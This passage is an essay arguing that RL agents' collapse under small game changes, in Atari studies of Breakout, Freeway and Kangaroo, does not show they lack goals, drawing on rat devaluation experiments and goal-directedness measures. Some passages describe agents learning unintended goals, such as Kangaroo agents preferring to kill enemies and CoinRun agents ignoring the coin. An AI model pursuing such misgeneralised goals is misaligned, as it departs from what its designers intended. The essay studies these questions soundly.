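# Why failure under environment perturbation does not show that an agent lacks goals

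## The argument from failure to having no goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program (the *agent*) acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and sometimes receives a *reward*, a score that the training procedure uses to strengthen the behaviour that came before it. Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Researchers often test agents on video games. By early 2015, a program from Google DeepMind had learned to play 49 Atari games and matched a professional human player in about half of them (*Computer learns to play classic video games*, Physics Today, 2015).

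Agents like these often fail when someone changes the game slightly. Some readers conclude that the agents never had goals, since anything that really wanted to win would have found another way. That inference can be faulty even if its conclusion is true, so rejecting it does not settle whether the agents have goals.

### Breakout, reward and policy

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to knock a ball into rows of bricks at the top, and loses one of three lives whenever the ball touches the bottom edge (Scientific American, *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*). A Breakout agent's reward is the points it gets for breaking bricks. The *intended goal*, meaning the outcome that the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue, is roughly to break the bricks and keep the ball in play.

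It's easy to confuse both of these with whatever the trained agent pursues, if it pursues anything. Reward changes the numbers inside a neural network during training, and afterwards the policy runs without it. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes what DeepMind's Atari networks learned as mappings between pixels and joystick positions. Such a mapping may or may not have a high score as its goal, and the fact that points shaped it doesn't settle the question. Press coverage was less careful. Physics Today described the program as receiving "the goal of getting a high score", and Popular Science, in *Google's New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can*, credited it with "the motivation to maximize its scores". *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning models often treat highly rewarding states as end goals. That is harmless as a modelling convention,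 but it isn't evidence about what a particular network pursues.

A *perturbation* is a change an experimenter makes to the environment after training to see how the agent responds, such as raising the Breakout paddle by a few pixels. It produces a *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. *Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a change that looks small to a human observer. Such a change may not be small for the network. If it trained only on screens with the paddle in one row, raising the paddle even slightly gives it screens unlike any it trained on.

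### Two studies of altered games

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic, then among the leading algorithms for Atari games) to train agents on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. They then tested the agents, without further training, on variations of the game, including one with the paddle a few pixels higher and one with a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around to reach the bricks. Agents that received only the image averaged 0.60 points per episode with the higher paddle and 9.55 with the wall. The researchers' own system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.42 and 35.22.

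Some caution about those figures. The standard deviation on the 0.60 is 20.05. The A3C averages come from the best two of five training runs. And the published table has no A3C score for unaltered Breakout, so it records low scores and not a measured drop. (A post about the same work from the company behind it, Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), does report that the A3C agent reached expert scores on the original game.)

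The two systems also received different inputs. A Schema Network gets a list of entities with their attributes (this pixel is part of a brick, that one is part of the paddle) instead of the raw screen, and Kansky and colleagues assume a vision system that supplies the list. To make the comparison fairer, they trained more A3C agents on the image plus 34 extra channels, which marked the kind of object each pixel belonged to and the positions of the parts of the paddle. The score with the higher paddle rose to 11.10, and the score with the wall stayed about the same, at 8.00. So the difference in inputs probably explains only part of the gap, although a network still has to learn to use the 34 new channels, and 200,000 frames is not much training.

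Another of their experiments is more relevant to goals. During training, six colours of brick earned a point and two colours cost a point, in random positions. At test time, all the good bricks were on one half of the screen and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good half and averaged 5.77. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with the extra channels. Kansky and colleagues take this as a failure to learn what causes reward. An agent would behave this way if it were indifferent to the colour of bricks, but also if it could not steer the ball.

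In a much larger second study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory, mostly making the games easier. They tested agents trained with six algorithms. Nearly all the agents had practised on the original game for 200 million frames, a thousand times as many as the A3C agents. Most learned from pixels alone. Those the team trained itself, using a common algorithm called PPO, received small greyscale images, four frames at a time.

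For comparison, they recruited ordinary people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Different parts of the preprint give the total as 128, 134 or 160. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one altered version for 15. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, while most of the agents lost more than half their score on most games.

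The table below gives average scores from Delfosse and colleagues before and after the change. IMPALA held up best among the algorithms that learn from pixels.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.35 → 10.31 |
| Breakout, all bricks turned red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | no human test |
| Freeway (cross a road), all cars stopped | 31 → 7.56 | 33 → 35 | 17.74 → 35.83 |
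| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In the PPO results for Breakout, turning the paddle red destroyed the agent's play, while another colour change that covered far more of the screen did no harm. Agents that received masks marking where each object was, instead of the raw picture, scored almost the same with the red paddle (256) as without it (259).

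The comparison slightly favors people. They always played the original game first, so some of their improvement may come from practice, and they had 15 minutes to get used to the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed frozen. For Breakout, the confidence intervals around the two human averages overlap heavily, which supports little more than the claim that people did not get worse. Even after losing three quarters of its Breakout score, IMPALA still scored about seven times as high as the humans. These caveats don't account for the agents' failure in Freeway, where a PPO agent mostly failed to cross the road even though the cars had stopped.

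### "It does not understand the game" and "it has no goal"

Kansky and colleagues write that A3C had not learned the causal relations of the game: that actions control the paddle and the paddle controls the ball. Vicarious made the criticism more sharply under the heading "Deep RL wins the game but misses the point". It described the behaviour of such agents as stimulus-response mappings that depend on brittle cues, which is still a criticism about concepts, causes and effects.

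Marcus was answering a widely shared video whose caption claimed that the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best way to beat Breakout. His reply is that it "doesn't really understand what a tunnel, or what a wall is", and that talk of such concepts is what animal psychologists call overattribution. His main Breakout evidence is the Vicarious experiment, so the two don't count as independent findings. Nothing in the passage concerns goals. (The tunnel had already invited rival readings without any perturbation. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) sets out two, one on which the agent plans many steps ahead and another on which the only intelligence lies in the design of the training. In favour of the second it cites agents that could dig tunnels and yet failed to launch a new ball.)

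Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and learn "misaligned" policies, meaning that the agents pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. If anything, their language suggests that the agents do have goals. In Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to reach her joey, they remark that agents prefer killing enemies to rescuing the child, and they call this a misalignment between the agents' goals and human ones. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* also makes a claim about competence, which it says can collapse when the rules or visuals change.

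It is hard to find anyone who claims that this kind of failure shows an agent has no goals. The closest example is probably Constantin's *Why I am not an AI doomer*, which mentions that a chess engine can't transfer to a new board format and claims that nobody knows how to build machines that pursue goals "coherently and persistently". This is weaker than claiming that existing machines have no goals.

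A reader might still infer from the way these systems are described that the one that fails has no goals. Vicarious opens by asking whether game-playing systems understand the objectives of the game, and later offers examples of the Schema Network's "intentionality" (the quotation marks are the company's) as it shelters from bullets and then fires at the aliens in Space Invaders. Kansky and colleagues write that Schema Networks deliberately aim to cause rewards while A3C struggles to adapt, which can suggest that A3C has no aims. But understanding a game is different from having a goal in it, and either can be present without the other. A beginner at chess can badly want to win with no idea what is happening on the board, and a person can understand Breakout perfectly well and have no interest in breaking bricks.

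### The argument in steps

Since no canonical version exists, somebody has to write one down. Let G be some particular goal, such as breaking the bricks.

1. An agent with goal G keeps attaining G while G remains attainable.
2. The change to the environment left G attainable.
3. After the change, the agent stopped attaining G.
4. So the agent lacks G.
5. So the agent has no goals.

The first three steps entail the fourth, so anyone who rejects (4) has to reject at least one of the premises.

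Step (3) is the one the experiments test, and it is mostly right, except that failure comes in degrees. When Vicarious raised the bunkers in its version of Space Invaders by 3%, the average A3C score fell from 44.2 to 34.5, while a random player scores about −9. The agent still attains G, though less fully than before, and the argument gives no threshold for how large a drop counts as failure.

The human players and the Schema Network are the evidence for step (2). If untrained people can cross a road with no moving cars, then crossing it is possible. But (2) can be true of one goal and false of another in the same game. With the monkeys removed from Kangaroo, reaching the joey is still possible, and people's scores went up fivefold. But if an agent had instead learned to go after monkeys, the change removed its target, and we can't tell from its score of zero whether it had stopped trying.

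The argument's main weakness is step (1). *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) credits Kenton and colleagues, and Turner and Tadepalli, with a similar idea, that goal-directed models should adapt and generalize well to settings outside their training. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but step (1) requires it to hold without exception, which it does only if several other things are true of the agent.

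An agent has to perceive a change in its environment to adapt to it. The Schema Network is a useful test case because its goal is explicit. Its planner picks a reward that looks reachable, sets the corresponding variable to "on", and searches backward for actions that would bring it about. If the vision system had failed to report the raised paddle, the planner would have produced useless actions even though the goal variable was still on.

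*The agent's expectations about the world must still hold.* A policy that has learned when the ball reaches the paddle's old height will move too late if the paddle is raised. Pong agents that have learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle have the same problem once the opponent stands still.

The agent also has to be able to carry out the new actions. Standard Breakout never requires it to aim around a wall. When Kansky and colleagues continued training a different network, an extension of A3C designed for transfer, with the wall in place, it needed considerable time to learn the new layout. We would expect this if the network lacked a skill, but also if it lacked a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a method for distinguishing the two, which first establishes that an agent has the relevant capability and then observes how willing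 the agent is to use it. The Atari studies skip the first step and go directly from training on the old game to a score on the new one.

With the three conditions written in, the premise becomes much more plausible and much less useful. Write H for "the agent has G", S for "it sees the change", E for "its expectations still hold", C for "it can carry out the new actions", and A for "it attains G". The repaired premise is

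$$(H \land S \land E \land C) \rightarrow A$$

and from a failure, $\neg A$, all that follows is

$$\neg H \lor \neg S \lor \neg E \lor \neg C.$$

A low score means that something on the list is missing, but it doesn't identify what. To conclude (4), we would need to show separately that S, E and C were all in place. The low score can't show this, because a gap in any of them would also produce a low score.

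A defender of the argument might retreat from proof to evidence: agents with G *usually* keep attaining it, so a failure at least counts against G. Fair enough. How much it counts then depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{agent has } G)}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{agent lacks } G)}.$$

If agents with G would rarely fail after this change, the ratio is small and the failure is strong evidence against G. If they would fail nearly as often as agents without G, because the change keeps them from perceiving what they need or requires a skill they never learned, the ratio is close to 1 and the failure barely changes the probability that the agent has G. The ratio depends on the agent and the change, so we can't infer it from a general claim that agents are brittle.

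The fourth assumption, that the agent was pursuing G to begin with, works differently from the other three. If it is false, then (4) is true, because the agent does lack G. But (5) does not follow from (4) without a further premise, such as "if this agent had any goal at all, it would be G".

People usually believe that premise because the designers rewarded G. But reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and during training any outcome that always accompanied G was rewarded as much as G was. For instance, agents trained to reach a coin in the platform game CoinRun still ran skilfully to the end of the level after experimenters moved the coin elsewhere. To establish (5), someone therefore has to watch the failing agent and check whether its behaviour is directed at any outcome. An average score can't show this, because an agent could score 0.60 points per episode either by moving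 the paddle at random or by moving it steadily and competently towards something that earned no points.

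## What counts as having a goal

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have several accounts of what a goal is, and the accounts differ on whether thermostats, rats and Atari agents have goals. Watching a failing agent to see whether it is aiming at some outcome helps only if people agree on what aiming at an outcome is. The first step of the argument from failure was that an agent with goal G keeps attaining G while G remains attainable, so the question for each account is whether it makes that step true.

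### Persistence and flexibility

In the middle of the twentieth century, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel each tried to define goal-directedness from behaviour, without supposing a mind behind it. Their common idea is that a goal-directed system reaches the same outcome from different starting points and by different routes, and makes up for disturbances on the way. (A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points. Nagel's answer was that whatever does the correcting must be able to vary independently of the disturbance. The marble fails this, because its position fixes the force that pulls it back.)

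None of them required a system to succeed under all conditions. Braithwaite called the set of conditions under which a system would still reach its goal its "variancy", and he required only that the set have more than one member. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, similarly argues that anyone who explains an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires has to study whole classes of sensory inputs, because a single episode is uninterpretable. A fairly small range of conditions can provide that variety.

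It is also difficult to infer goals from behaviour alone. Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A player who moves the Breakout paddle to the wrong place may not care about the ball, or may be mistaken about where it will land.

### Prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. On this view, an Atari agent has the goal of hitting the ball during ordinary play if assuming so helps us predict that it will put the paddle under the ball, and we couldn't easily predict this another way. If someone raises the paddle and the agent starts missing, that prediction is no longer useful in the altered game, but it was still useful in the ordinary one.

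MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compare two ways of predicting a system's decisions: the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal, and a blind guess that gives every option the same probability. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better the goal hypothesis does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{q\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log q(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

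Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the supposed goal. $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of predicted policies covering every level of success at $U$, from the worst possible to perfect. Each is the most random policy that reaches its level, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. The formula uses whichever prediction $q$ best fits the actual behaviour, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero.

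Their running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also says 80%, and its average log probability is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50,$$

while guessing gives $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

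Suppose an experimenter blocks the 80% mouse's nose, and it starts turning left and right at random. Its score drops to 0, although it likes cheese as much as before. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different parts of the environment. They add that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. If an agent had learned to chase the monkeys in Kangaroo, removing the monkeys would bring its score for that goal to 0 by definition.

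The score also depends on how difficult the task is. In a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for the best possible policy as they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score with respect to the task's own reward fell as the target grew, because more policies would have done well by luck. The same reasoning applies to altered games that are easier than the originals. With all the cars in Freeway stopped, an agent that only moves forward will cross the road, so IMPALA's success there is weak evidence that crossing is its goal.

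They also suggest, for future work, that watching how a system responds to interventions might separate "true" goals, which predict its behaviour well across distribution shifts, from spurious ones that happen to fit in a single setting. This gives more support to the argument from failure, since an agent whose behaviour falls apart after a small change looks less likely to have a true goal. But the test is whether the goal still predicts what the agent does, and it can do so even when the agent fails. If we know that a blindfolded archer wants to hit the target, we can predict that she will ask which way to face, though she may still miss.

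### Rewards, reflexes and habits

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner defends the distinction between the reward that shapes a network and whatever the trained network pursues. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect policies to learn goals that consistently correlated with reward. Getting a high reward recorded is one such goal, but there are usually others. Similarly, a sugar pellet strengthens a rat's lever pressing whether or not the rat presses in order to get sugar.

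A *reflex* is a response that a stimulus sets off directly, like blinking at a puff of air. Experience can attach reflexes to new signals, which can make them look purposeful. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal comes before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal. The pecking died away because the signal no longer came before food. But once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking in order to get food, getting food when it didn't peck should have taught it to leave the signal alone.

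A *habit* is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of how much the agent currently values the outcome. An example is reaching for the light switch during a power cut.

The pigeon certainly wanted food in some sense, since it ate when food arrived, but its pecking had no goal. This matters for the last step of the argument, from "the agent lacks G" to "the agent has no goals", because even if one behaviour is conclusively shown to be a reflex or a habit, the animal or network may still have goals in the rest of its behaviour.

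### Two tests with rats

A habit and a goal-directed action can look the same from outside, so it takes an experiment to tell them apart. In *outcome devaluation*, researchers make an outcome less desirable and test, without retraining, whether the behaviour that produces it decreases. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. In a separate stage, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. When they later gave the rats the lever without any pellets, those rats pressed it less than rats that had received the pellets and been made ill at different times.

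A later experiment in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows how easily the test can mislead.

1. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, an opening action and a final one, to get water. For half of them the opening action was pressing a lever and the final action was pulling a chain, and the other half learned the reverse. Then came one 30-minute session in which the sequence earned sugar solution instead of water.
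2. Right after that session, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other eight received the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.
3. The next day, all the rats had the lever and the chain for 30 minutes, and nothing they did produced any sugar.

Step 3 leaves out the sugar because, if it arrived, the rats could learn during that step that their action now brought something nasty. A drop in the action would then show only that they can learn. Without the sugar, they have to combine what they already know about the action with what they already know about its outcome.

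During the sugar session, the two groups performed about equally, at 5.8 and 5.5 opening actions and 6.9 and 6.5 final actions a minute. In the test, the rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the final action less than the other group, but the groups did not differ in the opening action.

It would be natural to conclude that the opening action was a habit. So Balleine and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which every rat had the injection straight after the sugar session. Before the test, half of the rats got to taste the sugar again and half got water. The rats that had tasted the sugar performed the opening action less. Apparently a rat that has been ill once doesn't yet know that it will find the sugar disgusting, and has to find out by trying it. The earlier rats had failed the test for want of that knowledge. (The final action, which passed straight away, is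 if anything the weaker evidence of a goal. Balleine and colleagues attribute its immediate drop to a learned reaction to signals of food, closer to the pigeon's pecking.)

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the same pattern when they made a drink more desirable instead of less. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hardly thirsty pressed no faster while very thirsty, unless they had previously tasted the drink when very thirsty.

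A rat that presses a lever less after its food is devalued may just have less energy. One way to check is to train rats on two levers that deliver different foods, since a general loss of energy would reduce pressing on both equally. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour to eat up to 15 grams of one food, so that they would tire of it, and then ten minutes with both levers but no food. They later repeated the test with the other food. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, another two-lever experiment, all three groups of rats, whatever drug treatment they had received, cut back on pressing the lever for the food they had just eaten too much of.

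The other standard test, *contingency degradation*, leaves the outcome's value unchanged but breaks its link with the action. The rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then starts delivering food just as often when the rat hasn't pressed, so pressing no longer affects how much it gets. A rat that presses because pressing causes food should slow down, while one that presses out of habit should keep pressing, because the lever is still there to trigger the habit.

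Together, the tests correspond to two criteria, which *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on both what the action causes and the outcome's current value. The two must work together, so that a change in the outcome's value alters the action *because* the animal has learned that the action produces that outcome.

Some lever pressing fails both tests. The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* pressed at the same rate after contingency degradation, and also after illness had put them off the food. They ate less of the food even inside the test box, so they did know that it had become unpleasant. Habits can also be quite precise. In *Stimulus control of habits*, two stimuli each signalled which of two levers rats should press. The rats still chose the correct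 lever after becoming averse to the pellets, and made no less effort than rats that still liked them. Someone who saw only how accurately they chose would probably have said that they were trying to get the pellets.

### Goals inside the agent

Heyes and Dickinson's 1990 account of animal action is representational. They argue that an animal's action deserves an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it comes from a belief about what the action does and a desire for the result. On this account, the animal needs a *represented goal*, an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it by whatever means are available.

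Ngo and colleagues define a neural network policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned parts that estimate the present state of the world, predict how actions will change it, and estimate the reward in each predicted state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and refines its plan towards those with the highest estimated reward. If the part that estimates reward has learned to pick out particular outcomes in the environment, those outcomes are the agent's goals. These goals can remain unchanged when the agent fails, as the goal variable in a Schema Network can.

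PlaNet is *model-based*, meaning it learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Most Atari agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn from experience what to do, or how good each option is, without a separate model of the environment. A standard reinforcement learning textbook compares this distinction to the one psychologists draw between goal-directed action and habit. After noticing the comparison, Adam Shimi asked in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* whether AI safety researchers mean the same thing when they call an agent goal-directed.

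Rohin Shah, whose essays had prompted the question, replied that model-based agents are usually goal-directed because they search for a course of events with high reward. But he thought powerful model-free systems usually are too, such as OpenAI Five (which plays Dota 2), AlphaStar (which plays StarCraft II), and AlphaZero's network without its look-ahead search. He sees a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness. To show that an agent may need no model at all, he gave the example of one that solves mazes by always following the right-hand wall. Shimi suspected that an agent that *learned* this rule would have had to infer it from a model of mazes. Shah said he meant a hard-coded agent, which still seemed somewhat goal-directed to him.

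Shimi also asked about a model-based agent that doesn't update its model when the environment changes, and Shah agreed that this makes it less goal-directed. His answer gives some support to the intuition behind the argument from failure, but goal-directedness is a spectrum, and an agent can be less goal-directed without lacking goals. The wall-following agent is reliable only in mazes without detached walls. It can circle a free-standing block forever, but that failure doesn't cancel whatever made it look goal-directed in the other mazes.

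Butlin (2023) also takes a graded view in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that training by reinforcement makes a system an agent in a way that training on labelled examples doesn't, because reinforcement is sensitive to the effects of the system's outputs. This sensitivity is a property of the training process, so it doesn't guarantee that the frozen policy would pass a devaluation test. But a policy labelled "model-free" wouldn't necessarily fail the test, because a single network could learn to represent outcomes and plans implicitly, as Ngo and colleagues point out.

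### A thermostat, a lookup table and a narrow agent

A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and does so from many starting temperatures. By Braithwaite's standard, that is enough for it to have a goal. On Dennett's view, it depends on whether talk of goals helps predict the thermostat's behaviour, and it hardly does, because the wiring diagram predicts it just as well. MEG would give the thermostat a high score with respect to temperature. On the representational accounts it has no goal, because nothing in it registers what its action causes and it can't learn. Turning down the dial does change its behaviour at once, much as if the outcome had become less valuable. But if an electrician swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and keep it on as the room gets colder.

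Even accounts broad enough to say that a thermostat has a goal don't require it to succeed in every environment. A thermostat can't keep a room warm if a candle is heating its sensor, or if a window is broken in January.

The lookup table example comes from Shah's essays, by way of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*. One program plays tic-tac-toe by working out the best move from the rules and the state of the board. Another looks up the right move for each position in a giant table. The two play identically, so MEG, which depends only on a policy's behavior, gives them the same score. Any test of persistence within the ordinary game would also give them the same result. Shah's intuition is that the program that works out its moves is more goal-driven. On a representational account, this is because it uses a description of winning to choose its moves, whereas the table contains only moves.

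Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. With the new rules, the searching program starts avoiding rows, while the table goes on making them. This is a real difference, but it appears only because somebody gave the searching program the new rules. Without them, the program would make the same moves as the table and lose in the same way. It would still have a represented goal, which the table lacks, because it would still be searching for what it takes to be a win.

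A narrow agent might be a policy trained in small, brightly lit mazes with cheese in them. In such mazes it does everything a representational account could require. It finds the cheese wherever someone puts it, works around new walls, and stops going once the cheese has lost its value. In a large or dim maze, it spins on the spot. On Braithwaite's account, its variancy has many members but is bounded. An observer can use its goal to predict what it does only inside that boundary. Its MEG score is high in bright mazes and close to zero in dim ones. It meets Ngo and colleagues' definition in the mazes where it plans. They treat a goal's breadth as a separate property and reserve the term *broadly scoped* for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations, a distinction that would be unnecessary if every goal were broad.

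### How wide a goal has to be

No account here supports the first step of the argument as it stands. What they support is a version with a range in it:

1. An agent that has goal G over a range of conditions R attains G in conditions within R, while G remains attainable.

A failure then shows that the agent lacks G over R only if the altered environment lies within R. The range depends partly on whether the agent can see the change, whether its expectations still hold and whether it can carry out the new actions. The content of the goal can also limit the range. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it turned out to follow them in French as well. Ngo and colleagues take this to suggest that it had learned something general about obedience. If it had instead learned the goal of following instructions in English, it would have failed a test in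 French despite having a goal and no fault in perception or skill. People have goals with such limits too, as when a chess player wants to capture her opponent's queen but has no interest in the queens on display in a shop.

If the range of conditions could shrink without limit, any behaviour could count as having a goal, even a rock's fall. Braithwaite's and Bennett's requirement helps rule this out. It allows a narrow range, but the range must vary enough that the same outcome calls for different actions. The maze agent meets this requirement, but a policy that always turns left doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues face a version of this problem, because a peculiar enough utility function will fit any policy perfectly. They deal with it by measuring goals over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions.

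Heyes and Dickinson raise a more serious objection, although they were answering defenders of animal minds and not discussing machines. They accept that a failed test may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Their example is a rat that goes from hungry to thirsty but keeps working for sugar water at the same rate, because it has never had sugar water while thirsty. But they warn against taking this caution too far. People find explanations in terms of beliefs and desires so hard to give up that they will extend them to sunflowers turning to the light, and such an explanation is worth little unless someone can say when it is *not* acceptable. The same complaint applies to a defender of an Atari agent who answers every failure with "that was outside its range".

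The rat experiments suggest how to tell a missing goal from missing knowledge. The experimenter specifies in advance what the animal needs to know, supplies that knowledge, and then runs the test. If rats that have tasted the ruined food, and refuse it when it is in front of them, still press for it at full speed, ignorance no longer explains the pressing, and it is very probably a habit. A game-playing agent should likewise be given the knowledge it needs before a failure is taken as evidence that it lacks the goal. Heyes and Dickinson are surely right that perturbations are needed somewhere, because behaviour that fits its usual environment will look rational there whether or not a goal produces it. But a drop in score alone is a poor test for a goal, because missing knowledge could also cause it.

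### Whether anyone can measure it

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* doubts that any of this reveals an objective property. Any goal can be described more or less finely, and the paper finds no general way to decide which description is right. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If it wanted cheese only together with olives, it is unclear whether that would still count as wanting cheese. The paper argues that examining the mouse's internal workings doesn't settle the matter either, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a goal may lie partly outside the head. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow and know nothing else about cheese.

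To support the point about mechanisms, the paper reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small neural networks, each of which had learned one of two sorting tasks. A second classifier, given a network's raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly.

The result is too weak to support such a broad conclusion. Reordering the internal units in a network of this kind doesn't change what the network does, so it is hard to find anything in the raw weights. Also, a network that sorts points into two classes isn't pursuing an outcome.

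Experiments can largely answer the questions about cheese. An experimenter can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first, and see whether it still goes. Each result rules out some descriptions of what the mouse is after. Some descriptions will always be impossible to tell apart with any practical experiment. But people who disagree about whether a rat presses a lever for sugar or for sweetness can still agree, based on a devaluation test, that it presses for what the lever brings. The paper accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users make the assumptions plain. Its scepticism is right only in that a claim about a goal always involves choosing which outcomes to distinguish and which conditions to consider. The range R in the repaired premise makes part of that choice explicit.

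Full scepticism about measuring goals wouldn't support the argument that failure shows an agent has no goal. If no measurement can establish that a system has a goal, a low score in an altered game can't establish that it lacks one.

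## Failures of seeing, predicting and acting

An agent's behaviour depends on what it pursues, what it believes and what it is able to do. Someone who sees only that a driver passed the airport exit cannot tell whether she had no wish to catch a plane, missed the sign, believed the exit was a mile further on, or was blocked by a lorry in the next lane.

A game-playing agent's failure can likewise be *perceptual* (it doesn't see what it needs to see), *predictive* (its expectations no longer hold), *motor* (it can't carry out the new actions) or *motivational* (it isn't pursuing the outcome in the first place). (When an agent no longer does anything effective after a change, researchers call it a *capability failure*, which leaves open what went wrong.)

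### A Breakout agent in four parts

A hand-built Breakout program might have four parts. The first finds the ball and the paddle on the screen, the second predicts where the ball will land, and the third moves the joystick until the paddle is in the chosen place. The fourth holds the goal, which is for the paddle to be wherever the ball will land. The program is crude, but it clearly has this goal, because the goal is written in the code.

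Suppose the program recognises the ball by its colour, and someone paints all the bricks that colour. It may mistake a brick for the ball. Bricks don't fall, so the program detects no falling ball and doesn't move the paddle, and the real ball drops past.

Raising the paddle does nothing to the program's eyesight but upsets its predictions. Say the ball is at column 10 and row 100, counting rows from the top, and in each frame it moves three columns right and two rows down. The program assumes that the paddle is in row 180, so it expects the ball after

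$$\frac{180-100}{2}=40 \text{ frames, at column } 10+3\times 40=130.$$

If someone has raised the paddle by eight rows, the ball reaches the paddle's height after 36 frames, at column 118. The paddle is centred at column 130. If it extends eight columns to either side, the ball misses it by four columns.

If we put the paddle back and reverse the controls, the program sees the ball, correctly predicts column 130, and pushes the joystick to the right, but the paddle goes left. The program keeps pushing right because the paddle has not reached column 130, and the paddle ends up against the left wall.

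In each case the score collapses even though the part of the agent that holds the goal is unchanged. Each failure needs a different fix: restoring the colours, correcting the row number, or swapping the wires. These failures can overlap (reversed controls could also count as a false belief about what the joystick does), and a trained network may not divide into such parts at all. But an experimenter can still try a fix that affects only one thing and see whether the score recovers.

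### Translating the screen

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) used A3C to train an agent on the ordinary game of Breakout until it reached 300 points, which took 43 million frames. Then they made four versions of the game that looked different but had the same rules.

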